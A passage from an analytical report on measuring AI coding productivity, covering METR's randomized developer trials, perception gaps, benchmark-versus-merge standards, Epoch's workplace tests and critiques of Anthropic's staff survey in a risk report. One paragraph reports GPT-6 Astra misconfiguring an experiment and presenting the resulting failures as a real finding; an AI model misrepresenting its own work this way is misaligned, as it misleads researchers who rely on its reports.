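| Tools | Copilot, 2022 | Three in-house features, 2024 | Copilot | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Result | 56% less time | About 21% less time | 26% more pull requests | 19% more time |

Familiarity with the code is the best-supported explanation for the different results. The two trials that gave developers new code found time savings, Cui's senior developers gained little on code they knew, and METR's participants lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. A model can often help a newcomer find out where things are and how they work. Someone who has maintained the project for years already knows this, and can often write the change in less time than it takes to explain it to the model.

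The evidence about general programming experience conflicts. In the Upwork trial, people with fewer years of experience seemed to gain more (p = 0.06), but so did people who spent more hours a day coding. Google's researchers saw a similar tendency among engineers who coded more, though it was not statistically significant. He et al. also cite a study in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers. The trials therefore don't show that AI helps beginners and hinders experts. A highly experienced engineer who has just joined a project may benefit a great deal.

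The standard for finished work probably also matters, since passing a fixed set of tests is usually easier than satisfying the maintainers of a mature library. However, METR's developers spent little extra time on repairs after review when they used AI. If strict standards contributed to the slowdown, most of the extra work must have come before submission, while developers were checking and cleaning up the code.

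Other explanations are more speculative. Completion tools offer a line or two that a developer can ignore with almost no effort, whereas an agent's answer takes time to request, wait for and read, so a more capable tool may add more overhead. Paying the freelancers for speed may have encouraged them to accept code that a maintainer paid by the hour would have read more carefully. These trials tested neither idea directly, and they differ from each other in several ways at once. A better experiment would randomly assign the same developers to work on their own code or on somebody else's, with and without AI.

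### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Benchmarks seemed to contradict METR's trial even more directly than the earlier experiments did. METR itself estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, and many tasks in the trial took developers about that long. A model that can do half of such tasks alone should presumably save time for a person who can check its work.

In August, METR (2025) suggested that the scoring might explain the apparent conflict. Coding benchmarks usually rely on automatic tests, which check whether a program behaves correctly in particular cases. Maintainers also want complete documentation, tests for the change itself, and code that fits the style and structure of the project, and automatic tests don't check for these. If models are much better at work that a computer can grade, benchmark scores will overstate how useful the models are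 on real projects.

METR gave agents open-source tasks to complete without help and scored the results in two ways. It ran the human-written tests from the original pull requests, and it reviewed the agents' code by hand against a rubric. Scoring the same code both ways is a good way to isolate submissions that pass the tests but fail the manual review. These would count as successes on a typical benchmark, yet leave a developer with work to do.

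The preliminary test in the 2025 trial produced examples of agents getting the core of a task right but leaving out documentation or important tests. He et al. cite earlier research showing that, in ordinary use, pull requests written by agents merge faster than others but reviewers accept them less often. This is weaker evidence than a blind review would be, because lower acceptance could also reflect distrust of AI or careless people submitting whatever an agent produced. However, He et al. also cite a controlled experiment that found no maintainability penalty when other developers later built on code written with AI.

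A rough calculation shows how a good benchmark score and a slowdown can go together. Suppose a developer asks an agent to do a task, and spends c minutes on writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result. With probability p the code passes the tests, and the developer then needs f minutes to bring it up to the project's standard. Otherwise the developer throws it away and does the task by hand in T minutes. The average time with AI is

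c + p·f + (1 − p)·T

and AI saves time only if p·(T − f) is greater than c. Take c = 20 minutes and p = 0.6, so that the agent would score 60% on a benchmark made of such tasks. These numbers are invented.

| | Passing code is ready to merge (f = 0) | Passing code needs 30 minutes' work (f = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert on the code (T = 60) | 44 minutes (−27%) | 62 minutes (+3%) |
| Newcomer to the code (T = 120) | 68 minutes (−43%) | 86 minutes (−28%) |

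The agent and its benchmark score are the same in all four cases. Only the expert with strict standards loses time, because there is less time to save and half of it goes to finishing the agent's work. The trials on the web server and the Google task resemble the lower left of the table, with unfamiliar code and no work required beyond the tests, while METR's trial resembles the upper right.

The formula ignores that real developers can often reuse part of a failed attempt and can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Both would make AI more helpful than the formula suggests. But an agent's mistakes are not always obvious, and a developer who keeps trying to fix bad code will lose more time than the formula assumes. The calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, but not how much of the 19% slowdown came from the gap between passing tests and meeting a maintainer's standard.

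### Models on Epoch's own work

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, and current models score far higher on coding benchmarks. Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, has tested whether these models also meet the standard of a human employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the output by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work.

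Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. According to Hong and colleagues, a score of 65% meant that every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it.

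They warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. A model can still misinterpret its own experiment. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have passed this work, but a researcher who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

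Models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one research organization, and most are not software maintenance, so the models may have scored lower than they would on a set of coding tasks. The models also worked alone, so the scores don't measure how much a draft would help an employee. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria might still save time, or it might take longer to repair than to replace.

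Epoch removed one task, a basic chart-making exercise, from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. In the calculation above, f was about zero and p was close to one for this task, which leaves a person little to do beyond asking for the chart.

By November 2026, newer models had not met the standard on the remaining work. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed better results on several tests of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, though the six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

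## Perceived and measured speedups

The perception gap is the difference between the speedup developers believe they had and the speedup measured. In METR's 2025 trial, both the developers and outside experts overestimated AI tools. While the trial was running, Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict its result, and on average both groups expected larger time savings than the developers did.

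| Source | Form of the answer | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the coin flip | Two times for each task, with and without AI | −24% |
| Economists, during the trial | One speedup factor for the whole trial | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, during the trial | One speedup factor for the whole trial | −38% |
| Developers, after the trial | One speedup factor for all their own tasks | −20% |
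| Measurement | Working time logged for each task | +19% |

### Where each figure came from

The developers forecast that their tasks would take an average of about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes, or 24% less, if they used it as well as they could. This percentage is calculated from the average times, not averaged across tasks, so long tasks affect it more than short ones.

The experts read a description of the trial that included a list of the repositories and the developers' experience with AI tools, so they knew the developers were working on large projects they already contributed to. The description gave the share of developers who had used Cursor as 25% rather than the true 44%, but this mistake should have lowered the forecasts if anything. Each expert predicted the average time without AI divided by the average time with it. They had at least some reason to be careful, because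 METR paid most of them $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero, and offered about a third of them twice as much. Under the $50 scheme, a prediction of no effect would have earned about $49, while a prediction of 39% less time earned about $18.

After the trial, each developer answered one question about how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. They entered 2 if it had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. Becker and colleagues averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks.

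An overall estimate like this can differ from task-by-task estimates even if everyone remembers accurately. Suppose AI cuts a 10-minute task to 5 minutes and makes no difference to a 110-minute task. The average saving per task is 25%, but the total time falls only from 120 minutes to 115, or 4%. A developer who thinks back over a typical task may report something like the average saving per task, whereas METR's measurement is closer to the change in total time. The result also depends on whether the answers are averaged as speedup factors or as times. If one developer reports a speedup factor of 2 and another reports 0.5, the average is 1.25, a gain. Converting the same answers to times before averaging gives 1.25 times as long, a loss.

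The fall from 24% to 20% is a poor measure of what developers learned, since they answered different questions before and after the study. METR did not ask them after each task how much time they had saved, so there is no way to tell which tasks they misjudged.

The trial's averages show that developers predicted well how long tasks would take without AI but were much too optimistic about tasks with AI. Tasks took two hours on average, and the raw average was 34% higher with AI than without. This implies roughly 100 minutes without AI, close to the forecast of 106 for those tasks, and roughly 135 minutes with AI, far above the forecast of 87.

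The developers' estimate after the trial is harder to understand, because by then they had logged their own times, which agreed with the screen recordings. If 135 minutes was a 20% saving, the same tasks would have taken about 170 minutes without AI, but the developers' forecasts for them averaged 116. Either they now imagined the unaided work as much slower than they had before, or they remembered the work with AI as faster than their logs showed.

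### Explanations for the gap

Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told IBM that it "does not fully speak to" why the gap exists. The experts never did the tasks and were even more optimistic than the developers, so much of the belief in a speedup must have existed before the work began, perhaps because of earlier experiments and benchmark results. How the work felt can explain only why doing the tasks didn't correct that belief.

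Developers may have taken less effort to mean less time, since some of them found the work easier with AI. METR had them rate the effort of each task from 1 to 5, which might make it possible to test directly whether the tasks that felt easiest were the ones whose times they underestimated. Becker and colleagues did not run this test, and they rely on interviews and continued use of Cursor when they discuss ease.

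Developers might also have left out time spent waiting for the AI, but the labelled recordings make this unlikely to be the main cause. Waiting took about 4% of the time on tasks with AI, so a developer who forgot all of it would remember those tasks as taking 1.14 times as long instead of 1.19. Also forgetting the 9% spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output would bring this down to about 1.04, still a slight slowdown. The recordings may undercount waiting, because one developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked, and labellers could have classed this as unrelated activity. Even so, developers would have to forget roughly a third of their working time to turn a 19% increase into a 20% reduction.

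Memorable successes are a plausible but untested explanation for the gap between perceived and measured speedups. When developers give a single estimate at the end of a study, they can recall a task that AI finished almost immediately more easily than small delays spread over many tasks. Exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, which left time to forget. Researchers could test this explanation by asking for an estimate straight after each task and another several weeks later.

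Finally, developers might have been judging different work from the original task. Someone who adds extra tests because AI makes them easy to write may correctly believe AI saved time on the larger job, even though the original task took longer than it would have without AI. The earlier evidence on scope suggests this probably explains little of the gap in the 2025 trial. METR later wrote that having AI did not seem to change which tasks participants did. The problem becomes much more serious with agents that make some kinds of work take very little time and effort.

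### Faster work and more valuable work

Suppose an engineer spends 36 hours a week on a main project and four hours on minor scripts, which take an hour each. A new tool lets the engineer write scripts ten times faster, in six minutes each, but doesn't speed up the main project. The engineer could now finish the same work in 36.4 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.10x.

But the engineer is tempted to write more scripts now that each takes less time, and can write 40 in four hours. Without the tool, the same week's output would have taken 76 hours, so the engineer can truthfully report a speedup of 1.9x. The extra 36 scripts were not worth an hour each before, though, so the week's work is not 1.9 times as valuable.

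METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift here. Uplift on old tasks is the time saving on the work people did before they had AI, uplift on new tasks is the saving on the work they choose to do with it, and uplift in value is the increase in what the work is worth. Let t₀ and t₁ be the time each kind of task takes before and after AI, and x₀ and x₁ the number of each that a person does. The two time-based measures, in the form METR gives them in an accompanying note, are sums over all kinds of task:

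uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the old-task and new-task measures of speedup. The old-task measure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that has become faster to do. The new-task measure is too high because it counts that work at the full time it used to take, which the person would often have been unwilling to spend.

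The gap between them depends on how useful the extra work is. If the value of the engineer's week is (hours on the main project)^0.9 × (number of scripts)^0.1, writing ten times as many scripts multiplies that value by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. If further scripts were useless, the engineer should write only four and spend the 3.6 hours saved on the main project, a gain of 10%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

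The ordering assumes that people know where AI helps and divide their time accordingly. The perception gap is a reason to doubt this. Someone who wrongly thinks AI is good at a certain kind of work may do more of it and produce less value overall. METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the ordering. METR's trial probably falls between the two time-based measures, since developers listed their tasks knowing they would have AI for about half of them.

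### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value, and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years but using AI agents for seven months. METR found them mainly through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong or unusual views about AI. METR paid about 70% of the respondents.

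One question asked how much AI had changed the time tasks took. Three others approached value from different directions:

- how long it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers and was surprised that the difference was not larger. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, this produces a speedup of about 3.9x, even if the website has little value.

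METR designed the questions about time and about the fraction of value to give roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. Apparently the wording of a question can determine whether a typical respondent reports a gain of 40% or 100%. The answers were moderately correlated across questions, which suggests that people weren't answering at random, although consistent but mistaken beliefs could also produce this correlation.

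For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. Respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The apparent growth since 2025 is based on their memory rather than an earlier survey. The 1.3x figure is close to the speedups that developers in the trial forecast and later reported, but far from the 0.84x that METR measured. The survey does not confirm the perception gap, because it covered different people doing different work and asked about value rather than speed. But it gives no sign that respondents had become more sceptical of their 2025 gains a year later.

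METR warns that the results are "not necessarily grounded in reality". Its own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group it examined. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the 2025 trial led them to give lower, more accurate estimates. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less.

METR also examined the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others made claims that did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

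The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of large gains. Nobody had to pay, the answers varied enormously, and METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries. Employers also receive much of the value of an employee's extra output, so the amount the employee would pay is a poor measure of that value.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

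AI companies also use staff opinions as evidence in their safety assessments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

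The most damaging criticism in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Even if every employee had chosen "<50%", the result would not show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 did not initially choose this lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but contacting only the people whose answers implied higher risk can only shift the result toward lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR objected that Anthropic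 still counted this person as agreeing that the model fell short.

METR thought the survey's wording could also lead employees to understate the model's abilities. The introduction described the survey as a main input for deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR cited its 2025 trial as a further reason to doubt that employees can judge such questions accurately.

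Developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 would be less capable than they thought, which would strengthen the conclusion that it could not replace a researcher. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their work, but whether a model could replace a researcher is a different question, and the trial doesn't show in which direction the employees' answers to it were wrong. The answer options and the selective follow-up are stronger objections.

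METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before replacing researchers entirely, a possibility that the survey's main question did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, so METR probably did not exaggerate its criticism.

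METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1%". For surveys that track research acceleration, it advised companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people assessing themselves.

### How far to discount later self-reports

The 2025 trial could be used to correct later self-reports in two ways. Developers believed they had a speedup of 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so they overstated the speedup by a factor of 1.25 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.49. One could divide later self-reported speedups by 1.49. Alternatively, since developers underestimated the change in completion time by 39 percentage points, one could add 39 points to later estimates of that change. Both corrections fit the 2025 result exactly, but they give very different answers for larger claimed speedups.

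| Reported speedup | Divided by 1.49 | With 39 points added to the change in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (the 2025 trial) | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.34x | 1.12x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 6.7x | 2.0x |

Nothing in the trial favours one method over the other. The size of the correction is also uncertain, because the measured change in time has a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. With the developers' average belief held fixed, that interval alone allows a ratio from about 1.3 to 1.7.

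METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure, so either correction would rest on 16 developers, and other people may exaggerate more or less than they did. METR's own staff may already have corrected for the bias, so discounting their answers could correct for it twice. Employees of an AI company may have more experience with agents, but they also have more reason to believe in them.

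Self-reported speedups are harder to interpret with newer tools. Developers in the 2025 trial could accurately report how long they had worked. In its February 2026 update, METR reported that some developers found this difficult with agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Developers who delegate several jobs at once have to estimate both the time they spent on each and the time it would have taken by hand. If AI also leads them to choose different tasks, the speedup they report can be far greater than the gain in the value of their work, even if they perceive the speedup accurately.

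Self-reports can also change for reasons that have little to do with the tools. Gupta (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*. The share of developers who claimed to save at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. Coding tools did not get that much worse in a year, but developers may have started counting the time they spend checking AI output, or different kinds of developers may have answered.

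Self-reports still have some value, because developers in the trial could judge where AI would help better than how much it would help. A median report of 2x is therefore weak evidence of some gain, but by itself it does not rule out a gain near zero. Very high figures deserve more suspicion, partly because they are more likely to include extra tasks that take little effort. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

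Large gains may still be real, and company records can be used to look for them without relying on self-reports. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

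## The follow-up trial and its selection problem

In August 2025, a month after publishing its finding of a 19% slowdown, METR began a second trial to see how developers fared with newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues released the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but said they did not trust them.

### Participants and tools

Ten of the 16 original developers returned. METR recruited another 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, compared with 246 tasks in 2025. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, but it cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

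The tools had also changed since the first trial, when developers mostly worked in Cursor and watched what it did. During 2025, many open-source developers started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### Results and the minus sign

| | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
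| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR describes the two new results as "speedups" of −18% and −4%. These figures are changes in completion time, so the minus sign means that tasks took less time, not that developers slowed down. The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time when they could use AI.

This wording has probably misled at least one group of readers. The estimate for the original developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged", which would make sense if −18% were another slowdown of about the same size. Other people read too much into the reversal. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts wrongly claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

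Both new intervals include zero, so the raw data from each group are compatible with AI making no difference. If the true effect were the same for both groups, chance would produce a gap between them at least this large about one time in three, so there is little point in looking for reasons why the returning developers gained more.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the change since the first trial. If all the intervals are 95% intervals, the drop from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 times its standard error, slightly above the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the comparison is rough, because it compares ten developers with the original 16, and the ten did different tasks for lower pay.

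### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR's main worry was a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One of the original participants was "torn" between helping with the research and using AI. METR concluded that it was systematically missing the developers who expected the most from AI tools.

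When METR surveyed the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR thinks that developers held back mainly because they now expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. If the coin flip ruled out AI for the two-hour task, for example, the developer would work 18 more hours and earn an extra $900 at the new rate, or $2,700 at the old one. Someone who values an hour of free time at $100 would be willing to submit the task at $150 an hour but not at $50.

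If developers hold tasks back before METR randomly decides whether to allow AI, the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks. It may not be fair if they abandon tasks after that decision. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest tasks in that group, AI would look less useful than it was.

Agents also made it hard to count the hours spent on a task, as some participants told METR. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does an unrelated job while the agent runs for 50 minutes. Recording 65 minutes for the task would include time the developer spent productively on something else, while recording 15 minutes would leave out any time lost switching between the jobs.

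### Ten tasks with four withheld

An example with invented numbers shows how much withholding can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves little time on six of them and most of it on the other four.

| Invented tasks | Average time without AI (minutes) | Average time with AI (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks where AI helps little | 100 | 95 | −5% |
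| Four tasks where AI helps a lot | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| All ten | 100 | 73 | −27% |

If the developer submits all ten, and many others with the same mix of work do likewise, a trial will find a change of about −27%, or a speedup of 1.37x. If they all withhold the four tasks where AI helps most, it will find −5%, or 1.05x. A larger trial would not solve this problem. It would give a narrower confidence interval around −5%, with nothing in the recorded times to show that the best tasks were missing. (A regression on the logarithms of the times, like the one METR used in 2025, would give −33% for all ten tasks, but still −5% for the six.)

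More generally, let s be the change in time on the submitted tasks, h the change on the withheld tasks, and w the withheld share of the work, measured by how long it would take without AI. The change over all the work is then

(1 − w)·s + w·h

Weighting METR's two estimates by their precision gives a combined change of about −6%, which can stand in for s. The values of w and h are guesses.

| Share of work withheld | Withheld tasks take 50% less time with AI | Withheld tasks take 90% less time with AI |
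|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10% (1.12x) | −14% (1.17x) |
| 30% | −19% (1.24x) | −31% (1.45x) |

The 90% column describes the developer whose 20-hour tasks would take two hours with AI. METR's survey found the share of developers who withheld any work (30% to 50%), not the share of work they withheld, so we can't tell from it which row is closer to the truth. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only 10% of the total work would be missing. METR believes that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, and that this limits the bias. The same formula applies to developers who refused to take part, but their share of the work is even harder to guess.

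### Biases in the other direction

METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. The sample probably underrepresents developers who depend on AI, since they would have to give it up for some tasks if they joined. That doesn't deter developers who dislike AI, who are free not to use it even when METR allows it.

However, other features of the trial could make AI look more useful than it is. Developers who have relied on agents for months may have become slower at working by hand, a problem that Nate Rush raised after the first trial. The developer who missed taking an Uber may be an example.

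Some participants told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited agents. If they also submitted more of these, the tasks in the trial would suit AI better than the work they did before they had it. This change in what developers attempt also complicates the estimate for withheld tasks, since saving 18 hours on a 20-hour job is worth less to a developer who would otherwise have skipped the job.

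Some developers said that the code itself, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they could use AI. These differences in quality could bias the result in either direction.

The developer who finished no tasks without AI is another possible source of error, because this person's times can be compared only with other people's. If this developer works faster than others on tasks with similar forecasts, the AI condition will look faster for a reason unrelated to AI.

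These biases are probably smaller than the effect of the missing tasks, though METR did not measure any of them. So "lower bound" is a reasonable judgement about the hours developers spend on their work, but less secure as a claim about how much extra valuable work they produce.

### Which tasks and developers gained most

An independent reanalysis of METR's published data looked for differences between tasks and between developers. It estimated that tasks across the whole sample took 6% less time with AI, the same as the combined figure above. It then split the tasks by the forecasts developers had made before the coin flip. Tasks on which they had expected AI to save at least an hour took 12% less time with AI, and the rest took 5% less.

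This supports METR's explanation, because it suggests that developers can tell to some extent which tasks AI will speed up. Withholding those tasks would therefore lower the estimate. The first trial also hinted at this, since AI did not slow developers down on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings. But the gap between 5% and 12% may be partly due to chance. The reanalysis gave no confidence interval for either figure, and its one-hour cut-off was chosen partly because it made the difference larger.

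The reanalysis estimated a separate effect for each developer but pulled the estimates towards the average, so that a few lucky tasks wouldn't produce an extreme result. The developer who gained most took an estimated 25% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.33x. That is far below the speedups some developers report. Both could be accurate if the largest gains came from tasks that developers withheld or from running several agents at once, but the reported speedups could also be exaggerated.

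The reanalysis also made a rough correction for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimated time saving to about 20%. The true saving could be lower, because METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. It could also be higher, because the missing tasks may include some that take 90% less time with AI, a much larger saving than in those favourable cases.

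### A slowdown is now unlikely

If METR's two groups are independent of each other, the combined estimate of −6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −16% to +5%. A slowdown of 19% is about four standard errors from that estimate, so on the tasks that developers submitted, the tools of late 2025 are very unlikely to have slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 did. A slowdown of a few percent is still possible on those tasks, but AI probably did better on the ones they held back, so it is unlikely to have slowed these developers down overall.

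The size of the gain is much less certain. In a *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR summarized the new data as suggesting that recent models "cause material acceleration". This is a stronger claim than METR made in its original post, where it called the data only very weak evidence of how much developers' speed had improved. METR believed that developers had become faster partly because of conversations with participants, and the first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge whether they are faster.

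Developers who declined to take part gave up money, so their refusals show how much they want AI, but they don't measure how much time it saves. In the first trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down. METR also cut the pay by two-thirds before the second trial, so better tools cannot explain the whole rise in refusals.

The follow-up does not show that the 2025 result was wrong. Early-2025 tools may well have slowed these maintainers down while later ones helped them. The change could be due to better models, agents that need less supervision, or the developers' additional months of practice. By February 2026, the slowdown was out-of-date evidence about current tools. But METR had not measured a large gain either, so any claim of one needed other evidence.

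### Other ways to measure the gain

Bowley doubts that anyone can still design an effective controlled experiment, since almost every developer now uses AI. METR is more hopeful and proposed several alternatives, each of which would reduce some of the second trial's problems.

One is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. Developers might accept a week of restrictions more readily than several months of them, and METR could check more easily that they followed the rules. But paying 57 developers $150 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost $342,000. Developers could also still easily put off the work that suits AI until the week is over. And a week is too short to find out whether the code is hard to maintain.

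METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, because half of them would have to work without AI for the whole trial. The estimate would also be much less precise, since differences in speed between developers would no longer cancel out.

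Some invented but plausible numbers show roughly how much precision is lost by randomizing developers instead of tasks. Suppose that, after correcting for forecasts, the logarithm of completion time has a standard deviation of 0.8 across one developer's tasks, and that developers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each, the standard error is about 0.06 when tasks are randomized and about 0.14 when developers are. METR would need to randomize roughly 370 developers to get the same precision as randomizing tasks among 57.

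Observing ordinary work doesn't require forbidding anyone to use AI. The simplest data are counts, such as METR's figure that Claude Code writes about 4% of the commits on GitHub, but these measure how widely people use a tool rather than how much time it saves. Transcripts of developers' sessions with agents contain more information. Amy Deng, a METR researcher, analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026, and METR (2026) published her results a week before the trial's results.

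Deng had GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng estimated the time staff spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

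Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Staff had estimated the time for 34 transcripts themselves, and in most cases GPT-5's estimates were longer. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. This was true of the equivalent of three and a half of one staff member's eight pull requests, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. People also don't spend the whole day working with an agent. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then has four hours of meetings gets through the equivalent of 20 hours in eight, a gain of 2.5x.

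The transcripts have the opposite gap from the trial. They leave out work that people did without Claude Code, perhaps because they thought the tool would not help, whereas the trial left out work that people refused to do without AI. Comparing the two still does not establish the size of the speedup, because Deng studied different people from those in the trial, and a range from a few percent to 13x would be too wide to be much use even if the people had been the same.

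The transcripts give some support to the concern about parallel work. The person with the largest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with about 1.1 to 1.5 for the others. METR infers that trials in which developers complete one issue at a time may understate what AI can do, and suggests letting them work on several at once. But this is only a correlation among seven people, and the extra jobs may have been less valuable.

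METR's list also includes questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. It surveyed 349 technical workers in the same spring, but they still had to guess how they would have done without AI. Tests of agents don't require this guess, but a good score may not translate into useful work. One such test, SWE-bench Verified, uses real software issues. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the code by recent agents that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

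The remaining proposal is to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did with their web server task. Developers then cannot withhold work that suits AI, although they can still refuse to take part. But they no longer work on code they know well, so the result may not apply to maintainers working on their own projects.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, participants all worked on the same problem with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing, but the pilot compares two models rather than AI and unaided work. METR's research notes up to mid-November include no new trial in which developers do their own tasks with and without AI, so the February figures appear to be the latest in that series.

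## More code, and how much more finished software

Records of ordinary work avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, and they let researchers see what happened to the code after it was written. But developers decide when to start using AI. The keen ones tend to start first, and they may have been about to produce more anyway.

### A company that tried to double its output

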